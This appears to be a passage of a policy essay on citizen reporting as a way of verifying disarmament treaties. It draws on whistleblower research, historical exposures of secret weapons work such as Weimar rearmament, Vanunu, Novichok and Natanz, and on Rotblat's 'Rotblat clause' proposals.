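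Evan's poll may be more useful as a measure of what neighbours would think of someone who reported. Portnoy noted that no law can protect a citizen from being shunned, but Evan found majorities for a duty to report in all six countries, from 54 per cent in Britain to 86 per cent in West Germany. A worker who knows this has a little less reason to fear the neighbours. But it is easy to say that other people have a duty to report, and opinions might change if the accused were a popular government.

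### Does a duty make a difference?

Evan gave two reasons why a real treaty might lead more people to report violations than his figures implied. First, a law makes an act legitimate, so people who approve of reporting in principle would find it easier to do. Second, social scientists had found that public opinion tends to move in favour of a law after it passes. Rotblat agreed about legitimacy, and thought legal backing would remove the stigma of spying on colleagues. However, Evan made an exception for a government that tried to undermine the agreement, and a government building secret weapons has a strong reason to do so. Portnoy already doubted that people would act on such a law, and thought inaction even more likely if changed circumstances seemed to justify breaking the treaty.

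Child protection offers much better data on legal duties, because many places require professionals to report suspected abuse. In 2009, Western Australia began to require doctors, nurses, midwives, teachers and police officers to report suspected sexual abuse of children. *Impact of a New Mandatory Reporting Law on Reporting and Identification of Child Sexual Abuse* (Ben Mathews, Xing Ju Lee and Rosana Norman, 2016) compared the years before and after the change. Reports from these professions rose from an average of 662 a year to 2,448, and the number in which investigators concluded that abuse had occurred rose from 160 to 327.

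The duty seems to have worked, since officials identified about twice as many abused children. But the share of reports that ended in a substantiated case fell from about 24 per cent before the law to about 13 per cent afterwards, and there were about eleven additional reports for each additional confirmed case. An unsubstantiated report is not necessarily false, because abuse is often hard to prove, but someone still has to look into it. The comparison has no control group, so growing public attention to abuse may explain part of the rise.

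An inspectorate might accept eleven letters for every extra violation it finds, if it has the staff to check them. The bigger difficulty with the analogy is that a technician in a secret enrichment plant would be reporting the state itself, whereas a teacher in Perth reports a parent or a colleague to a state that wants to know, trains teachers in what to look for, and can punish them for not reporting. The Australian figures show what a duty can do when the authorities support it, so they apply much better to a violation by a private company or a rogue group of officers than to one ordered by the president.

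In *The Incentives Matrix* (2010), Yuval Feldman and Orly Lobel asked more than 2,000 employees how they would respond to misconduct at work under different legal rules, including a duty to report, protection from retaliation, a reward for reporting and a penalty for silence. Offering money sometimes made people less willing to report misconduct they already saw as seriously wrong, perhaps because a payment made an act of conscience look like a way to get rich. Money mattered more when people did not find the offence very wrong.

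Most people who support a disarmament treaty would consider a hidden nuclear bomb about as serious as an offence can be, so these results favour a legal duty to report over a reward. But the results are based on what people say they would do, so they should be discounted as much as Evan's. People may also prefer to tell a researcher that they are motivated by duty rather than money.

Even if Bohn's criminal penalty for silence is a weak threat, it might help people who report by giving them an excuse. They can tell the colleagues they informed on, and perhaps a future employer, that staying silent was a crime. A protected right to report would not give them this excuse, because they would have chosen to speak.

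### Paying for reports

Szilard and Bohn wanted to reward informants. Rotblat was willing to cover their expenses but doubted that it was wise to pay them more. He accepted that money might sometimes be a useful inducement, but thought that people should report out of a deeply felt moral obligation and that rewards might encourage false reports.

Evidence from corporate fraud supports Szilard and Bohn's main point that money encourages people to report. Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010). Employees exposed 41 per cent of the frauds in health care, where informants can often claim a share of the money the government recovers, and 14 per cent in industries without such rewards. Health care differs from other industries in many ways, so rewards may not account for the whole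 gap.

In a laboratory experiment, Jeffrey Butler, Danila Serra and Giancarlo Spagnolo (*Motivating Whistleblowers*, 2020) found that rewards increased reporting without doing much to weaken people's other motives, such as conscience. Letting members of the public judge the whistleblowers encouraged reporting when the public understood the harm that the wrongdoing caused, and discouraged it when they did not. Melman's plan to spend the inspectorate's airtime explaining the treaty therefore looks sensible, even if the broadcasts never directly produce a letter. The experiment conflicts with Feldman and Lobel's warning about rewards, but it has the strength that participants played for real, if small, sums of money.

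The largest modern test of Szilard's idea is the whistleblower programme that Congress created in 2010 at the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices financial markets. People can report anonymously, and the law forbids employers to retaliate. If a report leads to a successful case with sanctions of more than $1 million, the informant receives between 10 and 30 per cent of the money collected, according to the SEC's *FY25 Annual Whistleblower Report*.

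SEC whistleblower awards are large but vary widely from year to year. The SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2024* (2024) records more than $255 million for 47 people, including about $98 million shared by two of them. In fiscal 2025 the total fell to a little over $60 million for 48 people. In the first quarter of fiscal 2026 the SEC rejected all 24 claims it decided, according to Whistleblower Network News' *SEC Denies All Whistleblower Awards in First Quarter of 2026*. But by the end of that fiscal year in September, it had made 65 awards worth more than $158 million, an average of about $2.4 million each, according to Smoak's *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026* (2026). Szilard's $1 million in 1961 would be worth more than $10 million today, so he was offering a larger and more certain reward than most SEC informants receive.

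The SEC received about 27,000 whistleblower tips in fiscal 2025, according to the law firm Outten & Golden. That is more than 500 for each person who received an award that year, though the comparison is rough because awards usually relate to tips from earlier years. Orrick (2026), another law firm, reports that tips, complaints and referrals of every kind reached a record 53,753 in the same year, nearly 19 per cent more than the year before, even though award payments fell by three-quarters. Advocates quoted in Whistleblower Network News' *SEC Annual Report Confirms Decline in Whistleblower Award Payments* warn that a stingy programme will eventually discourage people from reporting. That may happen, because news of smaller awards takes time to spread, but many of those who wrote to the SEC evidently had other reasons or hoped for an award despite the odds.

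Rotblat's worry about false reports is harder to settle with these figures. The SEC brought only 348 enforcement actions of all kinds in fiscal 2026, according to WilmerHale's *Numbers Tell a Story, Just Not This One* (2026), so the great majority of tips cannot have led to a case of their own. Some were presumably mistaken or malicious. Others may have repeated something the SEC already knew, described minor offences, or gone unpursued because the agency had too few staff. The SEC does at least remove the profit from invented stories by paying informants only after it has won a case and collected the money. This does little to stop people sending in hunches, which are free to submit and might earn them millions.

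This method of payment would be hard to copy in a treaty. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) calls the SEC programme a direct model for rewarding people who reveal secret AI projects. But the SEC pays informants out of money it collects from wrongdoers, and an inspectorate that catches a government with a hidden laboratory or a few bombs is unlikely to collect a fine. It would need a fund that the parties had paid into beforehand, with a fixed reward for each kind of violation. Szilard's version, in which the accused government pays, would depend on the cooperation of a government angered by the report.

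Waiting for proof before helping a reporter protects the inspectorate against false reports, but a weapons worker may need to leave the country the night their report arrives. The inspectorate could give any plausible reporter a safe place and living expenses at once, and pay the large reward only after inspectors had confirmed the violation. Rotblat's objection applies mainly to the large reward. Someone might still invent a violation to gain asylum, which is worth a great deal to someone in a poor or brutal country.

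Protection may matter more than duties or money, and even open societies provide it badly. In the fraud cases that Dyck, Morse and Zingales studied, 82 per cent of the employees whose names became public said they had been fired, had resigned under pressure or had seen their jobs change significantly. They had exposed companies, in a country with courts and laws against retaliation. Scher suggests extending asylum to the informant's family, as Clark and Sohn did. A government can punish a reporter who has escaped by punishing relatives who stayed behind, so a promise that covers only the reporter may be worth very little.

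## What happened when citizens exposed secret weapons work?

A few people have exposed secret weapons work in their own countries, though no treaty required them to. Their cases show how much an insider knew, who listened and what the state did next, which surveys cannot show. But because the secret came out each time, these cases cannot show how often secrets stay hidden.

### Germany after the First World War

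The Treaty of Versailles limited the German army to 100,000 men and banned an air force. Germany in the 1920s had much of what Melman later wanted, including a disarmament treaty, foreign inspectors in the country and a fairly free press. For the Columbia study, Melman asked E. J. Gumbel, a professor and pacifist who had helped expose Germany's secret rearmament, to write a chapter on how the rearmament worked.

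Gumbel thought nobody could make illegal arms on a large scale without help from at least part of a government, and Melman agreed. In Germany, the government organised the work itself. Some factories made weapons while appearing to make ordinary goods. Workers hid parts in hollow walls, and some crated weapons were stored on trains that moved constantly from one depot to the next.

Much of the public supported the army. RealClearHistory's *Weimar's Secret Rearmament* (2018) attributes this to resentment of the treaty's one-sided limits and to the poverty that followed the great inflation. *The Consensus on Defense and Weimar Prussia's Civil Service* (Bergien, 2008) describes wide national and local support, including from officials who worked with the army. Many Germans considered helping the Allied inspectors a betrayal.

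Even so, the secret kept leaking. The inspectors offered cash for information about hidden arms. In October 1926 dockers at Stettin became suspicious of three Soviet ships, insisted on seeing the cargo and found about 350,000 illegal grenades meant for the German army. The cash offers and the grenade discovery are both described in *World War I Versailles Peace Treaty*, a hobby history page that draws on Gumbel's chapter, so the exact number of grenades may not be reliable. According to the CIA's *The Lohmann Affair*, naval captain Walther Lohmann ran secret research projects that got out of control and embarrassed the defence ministry before officials hushed the matter up.

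The best-known disclosure appeared in March 1929 in the *Weltbühne*, a Berlin weekly edited by Carl von Ossietzky. The Atavist Magazine's *The Good Traitor* describes its readership as small but influential. Walter Kreiser, a journalist and aircraft designer, wrote that the coastal section of the airline Lufthansa was really a naval unit, and that the army had moved a similar unit across a Berlin airfield and renamed it to hide its purpose. Each had 30 to 40 aircraft, some of them at times abroad. The details are in BGH (1992), a ruling by Germany's Federal Court of Justice on a request from Ossietzky's daughter to reopen the case.

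Germany's supreme court sentenced both men to 18 months in prison in November 1931 for revealing units that a military expert had confirmed under oath were real. The judges held that nobody had a right to denounce breaches of international law in public, and that citizens who wanted the law obeyed could only turn to the responsible German authorities.

Kreiser fled to France. Ossietzky served less than eight months before an amnesty freed him in December 1932. After the Nazis took power, the Gestapo arrested and tortured him and sent him to a concentration camp, according to GHDI, an online archive of German history. He received the Nobel Peace Prize while a prisoner and died in 1938 from the effects of his mistreatment. People who expose their government's secrets therefore risk punishment by later governments as well as the current one.

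The earlier trials were usually less harsh than Ossietzky's fate makes them look. Tscheu (2026), in *Law, Foreign Policy, and the Question of Anti-Republicanism*, notes that the supreme court convicted journalists of treason in only eleven cases, most of them involving communists. The average sentence was 18 months in a fortress, a mild form of detention that let them keep writing, and amnesties often cut it short. But Szilard's warning about heavy sentences for espionage concerned Germans who had gone to the Allied control commission. Telling a newspaper may have been safer than telling the inspectors, the opposite of what a treaty's designers would want.

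Journalists could also be convicted for false reports. In 1925 the journalist Berthold Jacob wrote that many of the 80 soldiers who had drowned in a ferry accident were illegal temporary recruits. He had relied on hearsay, and the court found his claims were false. It still convicted him and his editor, because even a false story could give the Allies something to accuse Germany of. The judges also blamed the two men for not going to the authorities first. Their lawyers replied that the army ministry never answered such complaints.

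The disclosures did little to stop rearmament. The Auckland Star's *Arms in Germany* (1925) reported that the inspectors had complained of obstruction and hidden weapons. According to Tscheu, the Allied governments already knew about most of the violations and tolerated some of them. It is less clear whether they knew what Kreiser revealed. A historian who gave evidence for Ossietzky's daughter thought the article had added details to what they knew, and the earliest French intelligence report that anyone could cite was dated six days after the article appeared.

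German diplomats worried more about foreign voters than about foreign governments. In 1926 the German envoy in Brussels wrote that stories from the German press had little influence on experienced party leaders but affected the general public. In Ikle's terms, exposure was likely, but the loss that followed was too small to deter Germany.

Rotblat argued that a treaty duty to report would turn this kind of disclosure from treason into obedience to the law. When German judges jailed the journalist Walter Oehme in 1923, one of their main arguments was that the Treaty of Versailles bound states and not citizens, who owed their loyalty to their own country. A duty to report that applied directly to citizens, and that parliament had written into German law, would have removed that argument.

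But judges can overlook inconvenient laws. Ossietzky's daughter pointed out that the judgment against her father never mentioned the German decrees of July 1926, which had made it a crime to build military aircraft. The Federal Court refused to reopen the case because under German law a legal error is not enough for a retrial.

Politics could also change what counted as treason while the law stayed the same. In 1922 the chief prosecutor, Ludwig Ebermayer, thought that reporting a hidden arms depot was not usually a crime. He reasoned that the government wanted to comply with the treaty, and that prosecutions would suggest it had something to hide. Oehme was convicted a year later, after French and Belgian troops had occupied the Ruhr. A duty to report would have had to hold up under the same political shift. It would also have protected a letter to the inspectors more clearly than a magazine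 article.

### Mordechai Vanunu and Israel's bombs

Mordechai Vanunu worked as a technician at Israel's nuclear centre near Dimona from the mid-1970s until 1985. According to the *Sunday Times*, he was one of only about 150 employees, out of 2,700, who could enter the underground plant that separated plutonium for weapons. American scientists had visited Dimona several times in the 1960s without finding the plant. Before he left his job, Vanunu smuggled in a camera and took about 60 photographs.

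Vanunu took his story to the *Sunday Times*, which asked nuclear weapons specialists to question him and study the pictures. They found him credible, and the newspaper concluded that Israel might have as many as 200 warheads, far more than most outsiders had assumed. While its journalists were checking the story, an Israeli agent persuaded him to fly to Rome with her. Other agents drugged him there and took him to Israel, a few days before the article appeared on 5 October 1986. A court tried him in secret and sentenced him to 18 years in prison, nearly 12 of which he spent in solitary confinement. After releasing him in 2004, the government barred him from leaving the country.

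The report was about as good as inspectors could hope for, since it came from an eyewitness with photographs and experts believed it, but no inspection followed. Israel had not joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most countries promise not to make nuclear weapons and accept IAEA inspections, so it was not obliged to open the plant. The United States, its main ally, did not press it to do so.

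A duty to report under that treaty would not have applied to Vanunu, because Israel had not joined it. If Israel had been a member, the duty would have given him a defence in court, but I don't think it would have prevented his kidnapping, which was already illegal in Italy. Physical protection might have prevented it. The newspaper needed several weeks to check his story, as a careful inspectorate would, and Israeli agents used that time to find him.

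### Vil Mirzayanov and Russia's nerve agents

The chemist Vil Mirzayanov spent more than 20 years at the Moscow institute that developed Soviet chemical weapons. Toward the end he ran the department that was supposed to stop foreign spies from detecting the institute's work, which meant testing the air and water outside for traces of poison. He knew the institute had developed a new family of nerve agents, now called Novichok. The work had continued after Mikhail Gorbachev announced in 1987 that the Soviet Union had stopped making chemical weapons, and while Soviet diplomats were negotiating a worldwide ban.

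Mirzayanov first wrote about this in a Moscow newspaper in October 1991, but hardly anyone noticed. In September 1992 he and another chemist, Lev Fyodorov, published a second article in the better-known *Moscow News*, and he also talked to an American reporter. Security officers arrested him the following month, and he spent 11 days in prison. In early 1994 he went on trial in secret for revealing state secrets and spent several more weeks in prison during the trial.

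The prosecutors dropped the case that March. Foreign scientists and diplomats had protested, and Mirzayanov also had a good legal argument: the charges depended on lists of secrets that the government had never published, and Russia's new constitution barred courts from applying unpublished rules that affected people's rights. He later emigrated to the United States. An ordinary constitutional protection had given him some of what Rotblat wanted a treaty to provide, but Russia in 1994 was far more open than the Soviet Union had been, or than Russia is now.

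Many specialists believed Mirzayanov, but governments made little use of his information. Russia signed the Chemical Weapons Convention in January 1993, while he was awaiting trial. The convention bans any toxic chemical meant for use as a weapon, so it covered the new agents, but they were not on the lists that guide routine declarations and inspections, and Russia did not declare them. When Mirzayanov published their formulas in a memoir in 2008, the State Department told American diplomats to avoid discussing the book, according to cables that WikiLeaks later released. Member states added Novichok agents to the lists only in 2019, the year after attackers used one against the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal in England.

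A treaty duty to report violations would not have helped Mirzayanov in 1992, because the convention did not come into force until 1997, so there was no violation to report yet. It could have mattered to colleagues who still worked at the institute after 1997. The convention requires each member to make chemical weapons work a crime under its own law, but does not require anyone who knows about such work to tell the inspectorate. An inspectorate with an office for citizens' reports might also have noticed the 1991 article, which the press had mostly ignored.

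### The exiles who announced Natanz

On 14 August 2002 the National Council of Resistance of Iran, an exile group that wanted to overthrow the Iranian government, announced at a press conference in Washington that Iran was secretly building nuclear sites at Natanz and Arak. The group described Natanz as a plant for making nuclear fuel. That December, analysts at a Washington research institute published satellite photographs and identified the site as a probable uranium enrichment plant, which can also produce material for bombs.

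IAEA inspectors visited in February 2003. They found a small pilot plant and the beginnings of underground halls for about 50,000 centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. Their investigation later uncovered years of undeclared nuclear work elsewhere in Iran, and the UN Security Council imposed sanctions in 2006. This disclosure had the largest practical effect of all these cases, partly because Iran had already agreed to inspections and several powerful governments wanted to pursue the matter.

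The disclosure of Natanz may not have been citizen reporting. The exile group said its information came from its own network of sources inside Iran. Several journalists have reported that Israeli intelligence gave the group the information so that it could become public without being traced to Israel. The arms control scholar Jeffrey Lewis argued in 2006 that American intelligence already knew about Natanz and had told the IAEA before the press conference. These accounts could all be partly true, since the exiles might have had some information of their own and received the rest from a government.

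Who supplied the information matters because Natanz is often cited as a success for people outside government. If Iranian workers did, the case shows that insiders in a fairly closed society can get word out. If a foreign intelligence service did, it mainly shows that states sometimes want someone else to announce what they know. The public record does not settle which happened. No one has publicly identified a source inside Iran, so there is no way to tell whether the state punished one.

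A duty to report violations might not have covered the builders of Natanz. The rules Iran then followed required it to declare a new plant only 180 days before nuclear material arrived, so building one in secret was not in itself a breach. Iran had clearly violated the rules in other ways, such as by importing uranium in 1991 without declaring it. But a builder who knew the rules could honestly have concluded that there was nothing to report. To be useful in a case like this, a duty would have to cover certain kinds of undeclared facilities, whether or not the person reporting them could show that they were illegal.

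### Palestine, where the secret held

The British in Palestine had wider powers to search for illegal arms than any treaty inspectorate is likely to have, but by Melman's account they found almost none. The Jewish underground ran its workshops for about 20 years from what looked like ordinary business offices. One small workshop was inside a leather tannery that smelled so bad that British officers would not go in. Melman concluded that inspection teams should include people from many countries, since what seems normal or off-putting to one inspector may not seem so to another.

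The underground's leaders told Melman that they knew of no proven British agent in their organisation. They might not have known about a competent one, but the British record suggests there were few. The Arab majority had good reason to report the workshops but did not work in them, and the people who knew about the workshops were loyal to the underground.

From Germany and Palestine, Melman drew three conditions for making weapons in secret:

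- a core group willing to take risks for a cause;
- a large part of the population, along with a government or something like one, to shield the group;
- enough skill to make illegal work look innocent.

Melman thought that both places met these conditions, yet secrets leaked constantly in Germany and hardly at all in Palestine. The most likely reason is that Germans were divided over rearmament, while the Jewish population of Palestine was much more united against British rule. Most Germans may have supported rearmament, but there were still pacifists to write articles and dockers to open crates. A government can run a secret programme with majority support, but to keep it secret, it needs closer to unanimous support among the people who know about it.

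A legal duty to report would probably have changed little in Palestine. British law already banned the weapons, and the people making them saw it as a foreign ruler's law. Many Germans felt the same way about the Treaty of Versailles, which the victors had imposed. A duty to report is more likely to work if people think that their country joined the treaty freely and that the other members are keeping it too.

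Melman seems to have been too optimistic in thinking that public support like that found in his poll could have frustrated secret arms work in both Germany and Palestine. Many Germans did report violations, but rearmament continued because the Allies did so little about them. In Palestine, the workers would have had to put an international agreement ahead of the state they were trying to create, a choice that none of the six countries in the poll had faced.

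### Secrets that never came out

These disclosures do not show how often secret weapons programmes leak, because nobody can count the ones that are still secret. South Africa built six nuclear bombs and dismantled them before President F. W. de Klerk told parliament about them in March 1993. Foreign governments had long suspected that the programme existed. None of the hundreds of people who worked on it had exposed it publicly, so it might still be unconfirmed if de Klerk had said nothing.

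Dimona shows how misleading a single case can be. Vanunu, one of roughly 150 people with access to the underground plant, exposed it, which suggests a reporting probability of 1 in 150. At that rate, a group of 50 conspirators would have about a 28 per cent chance of exposure. But we know about Dimona because Vanunu talked, and we would not know about similar plants where everyone kept quiet. If there were nine such plants, each with 150 people, the true rate would be 1 in 1,500, and the group's chance of exposure would fall to about 3 per cent.

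The people in the known cases may also be unusual. A kidnapping or a secret trial makes someone famous, while an engineer who quietly tells a foreign embassy and goes back to work leaves no public trace. The known cases may therefore overstate how severely states punish people who report and how often secrets come out. But they may also leave out people whom a government caught and silenced before anyone heard of them.

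A fairer sample would begin with programmes that became known in some other way, such as through a government's confession or the opening of archives after a regime fell. Researchers could then look for insiders who tried to report each programme, and for what stopped the insiders who didn't try. The sample would still leave out undiscovered programmes.

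## What did Rotblat propose, and how have treaty negotiators answered?

Joseph Rotblat was one of Mordechai Vanunu's few prominent defenders. By late 1944 it was clear that Germany was nowhere near a bomb, and Rotblat left the Manhattan Project, the secret American effort to build one. The *Global Fissile Material Report 2009* describes him as apparently the only scientist to do so. In his 1993 chapter on societal verification, he considered what would lead other people to expose secret weapons programmes.

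### Why inspectors would need help

Rotblat thought that inspectors and their instruments could already verify cuts down to a few per cent of the arsenals of the early 1990s, but that verifying complete disarmament would be harder. Mian, Patton and Glaser (2017), in *Addressing Verification in the Nuclear Ban Treaty*, put the American and Russian arsenals at about 7,000 weapons each. If inspectors accounted for 95 per cent of one of these arsenals, 350 weapons would be unaccounted for. Those 350 would matter little while both countries kept thousands, but if everyone else had disarmed, they would be the only nuclear force in the world.

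Rotblat wanted more research to narrow this gap, and suggested giving the job to weapon designers, who would need new work anyway. But he did not expect any technique to come close enough to 100 per cent to satisfy officials responsible for national security, so he looked for a second system to supplement the first.

Citizen reporting can be worth having even if it misses many violations. Rotblat did not set out the arithmetic, but if inspectors miss a violation with probability t, citizens fail to report it with probability s, and the two failures are independent, then both systems fail with probability t × s. For example, if inspectors miss one violation in ten and citizens miss half, the two together miss one in twenty.

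The argument is weaker if the same trick defeats both systems. A few loyal officers might manage this by keeping some old warheads in a vault. Rotblat claimed that even maintaining a hidden arsenal takes many specialists and complex facilities, but he gave no numbers.

His argument was stronger for bombs that a country might build after the treaty took effect. According to a 1997 US National Academy of Sciences report cited by Mian and colleagues, if all warheads disappeared, the former nuclear powers and probably a dozen other countries could build a dozen simple bombs in as little as a few months in an emergency. A yearly inspection might come too late, but a technician could report the work to the inspectorate in the first week.

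### A duty for citizens and a register of scientists

The main part of Rotblat's scheme was citizen reporting. A clause in the treaty would require every member to make reporting both a right and a civic duty under its own law. He took the 1958 poll as evidence that enough people would report. He also wanted to start while countries were still dismantling their weapons, because he expected public attitudes to take years to change.

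The other part was a set of watchdog organisations run by scientists and engineers. They would keep a register of people with the relevant skills and note when someone changed jobs or stopped publishing. They would also look for employers who hired more young scientists than their stated work required, university projects with no obvious justification, and large orders for certain equipment and materials. Watching recruitment might identify new graduates whom Feld's census of specialists would have missed.

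Rotblat expected the watchdogs to have an easier job after disarmament, because the treaty would close or convert weapons laboratories such as Livermore in California. Once no laboratory had a lawful reason for military secrecy, a nuclear physicist who refused to discuss her work would stand out. Some scientists would still have innocent reasons for silence, since companies would have trade secrets and governments would rightly keep centrifuge designs away from would-be bomb makers.

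Rotblat thought scientists could do all this "without appearing to spy on one's colleagues". Much of the information is public, and reading a journal's table of contents isn't spying. But he wanted the organisations to monitor individuals who might join illegal projects. That means keeping files on named people, which can be intrusive even if every entry comes from a public source.

Most of the files would also concern innocent people. Suppose the register lists 50,000 specialists and 2,000 of them go quiet in a year. If 40 have joined a secret weapons project and the rest have innocent reasons, such as illness, children, a company job or lost interest in research, then 98 per cent of those under suspicion are innocent. To find the 40, the watchdogs would have to investigate all 2,000 of these colleagues.

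A register could also put the people on it in danger. Assassins have killed several Iranian nuclear scientists since 2010, and Israel killed more in air strikes in June 2025. A list of people who could design a bomb, and where they work, would help anyone planning another attack. Who kept the list would also matter. According to *Societal Verification of Nuclear Disarmament in the 21st Century*, the groups that now monitor nuclear activity are mostly in the United States and Western Europe and tend to study countries their own governments already distrust.

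Counting people is safer than following them, and it has worked at least once. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, guessed that they were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin. The change was visible across the whole field, so he didn't need to track individuals. Watchdogs could likewise publish totals for each speciality or employer, and leave named individuals to inspectors with legal powers and privacy rules. They would catch less this way, because forty missing people would show in a speciality of 200 but barely in a total of 50,000, and a careful government could keep publishing harmless papers under the missing scientists' names.

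### Loyalty to mankind

Rotblat considered the stigma of disloyalty one of the hardest problems for societal verification. People learn early not to inform on their own group. Children do not tell on their siblings, and trade unionists shun a colleague who exposes unfair practices. He accepted that a group needs loyalty to survive, but argued that its more aggressive members exploit the code of silence because it stops the people they mistreat from complaining. A government that secretly breaks a treaty exploits patriotism in much the same way.

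Rotblat's answer was to extend people's loyalty beyond their nation. Most people are already loyal to a family, a profession and a nation, and he thought the larger groups took precedence because they gave their members more security. Nuclear war threatened the whole species, so he argued that people now needed a "loyalty to mankind" as well. If Martians attacked, he wrote, everyone would instantly forget their national differences, and a danger of their own making should unite them too. He thought scientists already felt much of this loyalty because their work crosses borders.

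The history of secret weapons work gives him little support. The *Global Fissile Material Report* describes three eminent scientists who put their country first:

- Fritz Haber ran Germany's chemical weapons work in the First World War and never expressed moral misgivings about it. In his farewell letter to his institute in 1933, he wrote of serving mankind in peace and the fatherland in war.
- Andrei Sakharov helped design Soviet nuclear weapons because he believed his country had to keep pace with the United States. He began to speak out about the arms race only after it had caught up.
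- Ken Alibek joined the Soviet biological weapons agency in 1975 and learned that its work violated the 1972 treaty banning such weapons. He also heard that the Americans had a secret programme of their own, and on that basis had no difficulty doing the work. He later left the country and revealed the details.

Alibek's case is the most awkward for Rotblat, because a treaty already banned his work. It is not a full test, since the treaty did not require him to report violations and had no inspectorate to receive reports. But it suggests that a government can keep its scientists quiet just by telling them the other side is cheating. Someone who believes this may even think the secret work makes the world safer.

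The report concluded that scientists elsewhere would refuse weapons work and expose it only after scientists in the nuclear-armed states had stopped doing it. Rotblat would largely have agreed, since he assumed that governments were already serious about abolition and that the United Nations could enforce it. But he also wanted the new loyalty to help make abolition possible. If that loyalty mostly develops after countries disarm, it cannot do much to reassure them beforehand.

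Rotblat also expected governments to object that a treaty should not dictate their laws. He replied that every treaty gives up some sovereignty, noting that Britain's House of Commons had accepted the precedence of European law. He also argued that countries would have to abandon the idea of the nation-state as the supreme power. The first reply is much stronger. Although Britain left the European Union in 2020, partly because many voters wanted their own parliament to have the final say, arms control treaties routinely require new national laws, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does.

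Rotblat thought that secrecy laws would stop being an obstacle once the treaty itself required people to report. His list of people whom governments had punished for following their conscience did not help his argument, because alongside Sakharov and Vanunu it included the Rosenbergs, an American couple whom the United States executed in 1953. Julius Rosenberg had spied for the Soviet Union. Reporting a violation to an international inspectorate is very different from giving secrets to a rival government, and a patriot might accept the first while hating the second. That distinction depends on the inspectorate preventing leaks to rivals.

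### The Model Nuclear Weapons Convention

The most detailed version of the duty is in the *Model Nuclear Weapons Convention*, a draft treaty to abolish nuclear weapons. Groups of lawyers, scientists and doctors wrote it in the 1990s and later revised it, and Costa Rica and Malaysia submitted it to the United Nations. The text that the United Nations circulated in 2008 includes the rule that "Persons shall report any violations of this Convention to the Agency", the draft's inspectorate. This duty overrides national security laws and employment contracts. Vanunu claimed that he had signed Israel's secrecy law before anyone told him he would be working on nuclear weapons, but under the draft the duty to report would have applied regardless of what he had signed or when.

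The draft gives people who report several kinds of protection:

- No one may arrest, prosecute or try them for giving information about a known or suspected violation.
- Employers may not discriminate against them, or against workers who oppose something they suspect is a violation.
- If a national authority rules against them because of their report, they can appeal to the Agency, whose decision is final.
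- If they are in danger at home, they have a right to asylum in every other member country.

The draft requires people to report violations, but it also protects them if they report suspicions. A technician who knows that a warehouse contains an illegal enrichment plant would have to report it to the Agency. A farmer who is only suspicious of the guards and the new power line would be protected if they reported it, but would not have to. The article that creates the duty sets no penalty for failing to report.

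Square brackets in the draft mark three provisions as unsettled: the condition that a reporter must act in good faith, the option of paying for important information, and the rule that the Agency keeps reports confidential until someone brings formal charges. Few insiders would risk writing without the confidentiality rule. Under another clause, Agency staff are expected to take up doubts raised by confidential sources with the government concerned before going to the Agency's executive council. This also puts insiders in danger, because an official who receives a very specific question may be able to guess who prompted it.

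The draft also addresses a problem that Rotblat did not discuss. The people who know most about a secret bomb have usually helped to build it, so a duty to report would force them to confess to a crime, which many legal systems do not allow. The draft lets the Agency exempt people from punishment if they admit a violation before the Agency learns of it from anyone else.

Exempting only the first person to confess from punishment could persuade more than the few engineers who feel guilty. People have little reason to speak when they expect everyone else in their group to keep quiet, but under this rule each engineer would have to worry that a colleague will confess first. That worry would be stronger if the exemption were certain, but the draft lets the Agency decide whether to grant it after considering how serious the violation was.

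Governments never began negotiating the convention. In 2009 the International Panel on Fissile Materials suggested a smaller first step in its *Global Fissile Material Report*. The IAEA had no formal channel for individuals to report breaches of the existing Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the panel thought it should have one. The panel's model was the International Criminal Court, whose prosecutor accepts information from anyone. The prosecutor needs a reasonable basis to open an investigation, tells the senders what was decided and why, and can draw on a witness protection unit.

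Disarming Conflict's *Can civil society help to verify nuclear disarmament?* (2009) added the example of the Landmine Monitor, an annual report in which campaigners assess how countries carry out the treaty banning anti-personnel mines. Both examples show that governments will join treaties under which outsiders report on them. But the court and the Monitor rely on volunteers, so neither is a precedent for a duty to report. The panel also recognized that governments might resist even a voluntary channel. Some like giving the IAEA information about countries they consider rogues, but worry that their own citizens would use the same channel to report on them.

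### The Rotblat clause

Citizen reporting came up again in 2016, when a UN working group on nuclear disarmament included it in a list of possible verification measures. The list closely follows a summary of the Model Convention in *Supporting Nuclear Non-Proliferation and Disarmament* (2015). That December, the General Assembly called for negotiations on a treaty to ban nuclear weapons. None of the nuclear-armed states took part in the negotiations.

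In June 2017, when negotiators already had a draft text, Mian and colleagues proposed adding a "Rotblat clause". Their article quotes Rotblat's description of the right and duty but offers no treaty language. They wanted members to pass laws that required all citizens to report "possible prohibited activities" and protected those who did. The word "possible" makes this duty broader than the one in the Model Convention, so the farmer as well as the technician might have to report.

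Mian and colleagues thought reports would be especially important for exposing research. They cited a list of possible signs of a weapons programme, including computer codes that simulate how materials behave under extreme pressure, neutron generators, and the machining of plutonium or uranium into hollow spheres. Almost all of this work can be done indoors, and some of it needs little more than a computer.

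The treaty that the conference adopted on 7 July 2017 has no such clause. Al-Sayed, Glaser and Mian wrote in their 2023 workshop report only that "It was not agreed." They gave no reason, though two of them had proposed the clause and probably knew more. The most likely explanations come from the rest of the negotiations.

One explanation is that the clause's detailed rules for informants were too specific for the treaty. Countries disagreed about how to handle verification, and the final text settles very little of it. Members keep their existing inspection agreements with the IAEA, and an authority to be chosen later will check any nuclear-armed state that disarms.

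The negotiating countries also had little to gain from the proposal. All but seven of the 130 participants already had comprehensive inspection agreements in force with the IAEA. A duty to report would have applied to their own citizens at once, while nuclear-armed countries stayed outside the treaty. Some of these governments do not want their citizens to inform on them about anything. The proposal also came when only a few weeks of talks were left.

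Ignorance of the idea and concern for sovereignty are less convincing explanations. The negotiators probably knew of the idea, because a diplomat from Costa Rica, which had sponsored the Model Convention, chaired the talks. Sovereignty cannot be the whole explanation, since the treaty requires members to pass criminal laws against the activities it bans. A scientist who works on a bomb in a member country therefore commits a crime, but the treaty does not require a colleague who knows about the work to report it.

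Rotblat had suggested putting his clause into every new treaty to see whether governments would accept it. The 2017 negotiations were about as favourable a test as possible, because the governments taking part favoured abolition and had no nuclear weapons to hide. The clause's failure even there is a bad sign, although it was proposed so late that negotiators may never have properly considered it.

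### After 2017

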